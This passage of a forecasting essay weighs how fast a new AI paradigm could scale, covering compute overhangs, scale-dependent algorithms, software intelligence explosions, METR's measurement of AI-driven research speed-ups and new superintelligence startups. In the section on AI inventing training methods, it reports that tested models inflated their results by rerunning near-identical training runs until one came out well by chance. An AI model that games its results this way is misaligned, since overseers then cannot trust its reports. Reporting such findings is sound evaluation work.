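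The comparison also fails on hardware. AlphaZero took a few dozen person-years and over 5,000 chips, while Byrnes's team would have about ten chips. He expects a system that can learn anything to need less training compute than AlphaZero needed for Go. No small team in the main cases brought a method to maturity on the hardware used to first demonstrate it and also went far beyond human ability. AlexNet's successors came closest. They used one to eight GPUs in most of the experiments for which they reported hardware, but were only slightly better than a trained person at labelling photographs.

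## Would existing data centres and AI researchers make the next case faster?

Scott Alexander argued in May 2026 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that a small team might prove a new method on ten chips, and a large company that saw the result could then run it on 100,000. He said the industry spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and has now done that work. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, he argued, any leading laboratory willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

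The amount of available compute has certainly changed. At 30% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. GPT-3's final training run would take them

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 10,500 seconds

or about three hours. GPT-4's run would take about eight days, if Epoch AI's rough estimate of its compute is right. In practice a model as small as GPT-3 would not keep so many chips busy, so the run would take longer, but nobody would have to build a cluster first.

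### What filled the earlier delays

Existing data centres can only remove delays caused by a shortage of compute. Developers also spent time looking for improvements, collecting data and deciding whether to invest. The table gives a rough judgement of what took longest in each case.

| Period | Months | What took most of the time | Likely saving with today's data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet | 38 | Finding improvements | Moderate, from faster experiments |
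| Go move predictors to AlphaZero | 36 | Finding improvements | Small, since Google already had the chips |
| Transformer to GPT-3 | 35 | Collecting text, building a cluster and its software, deciding that scale was worth the money | Large |
| GPT-3 to ChatGPT | 30 | Feedback training, larger models, making a product | Uncertain |
| o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | Working out or finishing an unpublished method | None, since the chips already existed |

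The image recognition teams used the same training photographs throughout. The largest VGG network took two to three weeks to train on four GPUs, and one H100 could do this in about ten hours. Faster training would have let each team test more ideas, but ResNet also relied on batch normalisation, which another company had to invent and publish first. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's two training runs took 43 days in total, about 4% of the three years.

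GPT-3 fits Alexander's argument best. OpenAI had most of the design by 2018, and then needed a much larger cluster, software to run it, far more text and a reason to spend millions of dollars. Large companies now have all of these. But GPT-3 came out 35 months after the transformer, and ChatGPT took another 30, so the argument's "most" is too strong unless much of the later work was also scaling.

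Reasoning models offer a more direct test, because their developers already had chips and pretrained models when the method appeared. Compute for the new training stage grew tenfold between o1 and o3, which OpenAI released four months apart. That is about as fast as Alexander would predict, though the new method built on language models rather than replacing them.

### When spare compute doesn't help

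Forecasters use the term *compute overhang* for existing computing power that could be used for a new method as soon as it works. A large overhang makes a rapid takeoff more likely, but only if the method can use the existing chips, because developers can then scale it up without the years they would normally wait for more hardware.

Recurrent networks used parallel chips inefficiently because each step had to wait for the one before. A brain-like method might have the same problem. If it ran chips at 1% of their peak speed instead of 30%, 100,000 chips would do the work of about 3,300 at the higher speed.

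A new method may also need data that nobody has collected. AlphaFold 2 learned from half a century of laboratory results, which more chips would not have produced sooner. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists the need for data from real-world experiments among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress even if AI agents become good researchers. A system learning to run a company, for example, would have to wait for customers to respond.

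Finally, the owner of the chips has to be willing to divert them. At $2 per chip-hour, using 100,000 chips for a month costs

100,000 × 720 hours × $2 = $144 million

and the company gives up whatever else it would have done with them. Alexander himself expects leading laboratories to avoid this risk for as long as language models keep improving with scale. If that stopped, he thinks they would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already had lying around, and progress would then continue from where it left off.

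This reluctance to invest probably matters most before a method has been shown to work. Three companies released reasoning models within half a year of o1-preview, and a paradigm that clearly beat the best language models would be at least as hard to ignore.

### Proving an idea on a few chips

Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet, said in a November 2025 interview that it did not take many GPUs to show that AlexNet or the transformer worked. AlexNet trained on two GPUs and the large transformer on eight, which supports his claim. He has a stake in this conclusion because he now runs a small company looking for new methods.

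But both examples are methods that worked at small scale. Epoch AI points out that feedback training and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2, although both matter a lot for models the size of GPT-4. Someone could have had either idea in 2019, tested it on the best model available and dropped it. A small test can also make an idea look better than it is. The same essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

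Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives examples of both errors. Filtering the training data helps small models, but one study found that it hurts once there is enough compute. Gundlach and colleagues credited mixture-of-experts designs with a twofold saving at every scale. Two later studies found that the saving grows with compute, though one put it at 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP.

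Sutskever's observation is therefore good evidence that a small team can discover a new paradigm, but weaker evidence that it can recognise one. Recognising one is easier than it was in 2019, because anyone can now download a large pretrained model and test an idea on it. For example, Microsoft's reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning took under 10²⁰ FLOP, about four days on one H100. But this only helps with methods that build on language models, and a brain-like paradigm might not.

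### If the gains depend on scale

Scale-dependence also affects how large a jump the next paradigm could bring. Forethought notes that an improvement worth 3-fold today might be worth 100-fold if people found it later and applied it with more compute. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have been obviously better than an LSTM, perhaps by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one. By this reasoning, a late discovery has a larger advantage and is easier to notice, so a compute overhang would make the next paradigm's first year more abrupt than the transformer's.

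The same property could hold back AI systems that do AI research. Many forecasts of rapid takeoff rely on a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without new chips. Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 with the compute that developers actually used, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch to transformers.

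The usual model of such an explosion has one crucial number, *r*, the return on research effort. Doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2 to the power *r*. Suppose that AI does all the research and that its output rises in proportion to efficiency. Each doubling of total effort then takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before:

- if *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so progress keeps accelerating
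- if *r* = 0.5, each takes 41% longer, so progress slows down

Epoch AI reports that published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. The estimates probably understate how fast software has improved, which would make the true *r* higher. But they also count gains from larger training runs as the result of researchers' work, which would make it lower. The essay concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author previously thought, and gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a year.

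Forethought is less sure of the direction. If each level of compute makes a different set of improvements available, the rate at which people found them at 10¹⁸ FLOP is a poor guide to what AI researchers would find at 10²⁷. There might be far more to discover, but nobody has evidence for that, whereas small experiments do support the slower rate at fixed compute. Based on those experiments, a limit on the size of training runs would slow AI-driven research more than past efficiency trends suggest.

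### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best current evidence on AI labour comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

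METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which includes models the company has not released. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

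METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Nostalgebraist's rival explanation, a one-off boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, could still account for part of the speed-up.

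The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than twice the research labour, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Suppose that better software and larger training runs normally contribute equally to progress. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total:

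(1 + 3) ÷ (1 + 1) = 2

Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of each, so tripling it with the same compute takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 times as much, then raises the guess to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12-fold.

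Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also give them more compute for experiments. The argument uses a similar formula, which comes from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. Tadepalli calculates that counting the extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

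In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought takes METR's result as proof against the strongest bottleneck theories, which hold that extra labour achieves little unless compute grows faster too. But he assumes that only labour had sped up. If Anthropic also expanded its experiments, the result doesn't refute those theories. Davidson still finds it plausible that bottlenecks will appear later, and thinks METR's report provides little evidence about scale-dependence. He regards the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating.

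Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are also quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomised trial in which people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial covers only one task with a clear score, and it compares the two models only with each other, so it does not show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

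### Can AI invent the missing improvements?

Speeding up researchers is different from replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch chose it because the tested models had never seen it. Epoch gave each model a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access.

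OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A person would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the AI saves.

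Newer models' training data probably included the human paper, so testing them could no longer show whether they would have invented the method. They still didn't match the paper's results. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results.

The test covers one invention, and its budget was about 2% of the GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for R1. But its result is consistent with that of Kirgis and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), which used different tasks. Agents in that study worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

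Models are much better at carrying out a known procedure. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol ran the later training stages of a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a brief prompt. Sol found the settings, chose the GPUs, started the program and checked that it was running.

AI labour of this kind would have shortened some of the older cases more than others. Much of the work on GPT-3 was engineering and data cleaning, which agents now do well. Some of the gains in Go came from adding published components such as residual blocks to an existing program, and agents could have tested many of those quickly. Inventing the residual connection took an original insight. AI had solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics by late 2026, so this kind of insight may well not stay out of its reach for long, though a new training method takes longer to check than a proof.

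AI labour is also expensive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers each use AI worth more than $7,000 a day at public prices. For ten people working 250 days a year, that comes to at least $17.5 million. Some new companies could easily pay that much, but a university group could not.

### Small teams with billions of dollars

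Two of the people behind the older cases now lead companies that are betting on new methods. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. By January 2026 it had raised $3 billion, and investors reportedly valued it at up to $30 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*. If it spent all of that money on chips at $2 per hour, it could buy

1.5 billion hours × 3,600 × 0.3 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

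or over 70 times the estimate for GPT-4. A company cannot spend its whole budget this way, but even a tenth of it would pay for several runs of GPT-4's size. With enough investors, a dozen people can now run tests on a scale that only a company like Google could afford in 2017.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, formed Ineffable Intelligence in London in November 2025. In January 2026 it was hiring researchers and looking for investors. Kahn quotes its aim as "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Some of Silver's former colleagues on AlphaGo and AlphaZero founded Reflection AI, which also says it is pursuing superintelligence.

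Like Byrnes, Silver expects the strongest systems to learn from experience instead of imitating people. He argues that language models are limited by what people already know. Kahn illustrates the point with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Expert commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it later proved to be a key to winning. If people had been rating the program's moves during training, they might have taught it never to play that one.

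Kahn's account describes no working system from either company, so the timing had not started for either by January 2026. Silver's company also faces a problem that buying chips alone can't solve. AlphaZero had a perfect simulator of Go, but for most of the knowledge Silver wants a system to discover, someone first has to build a simulator or let the system learn in the real world.
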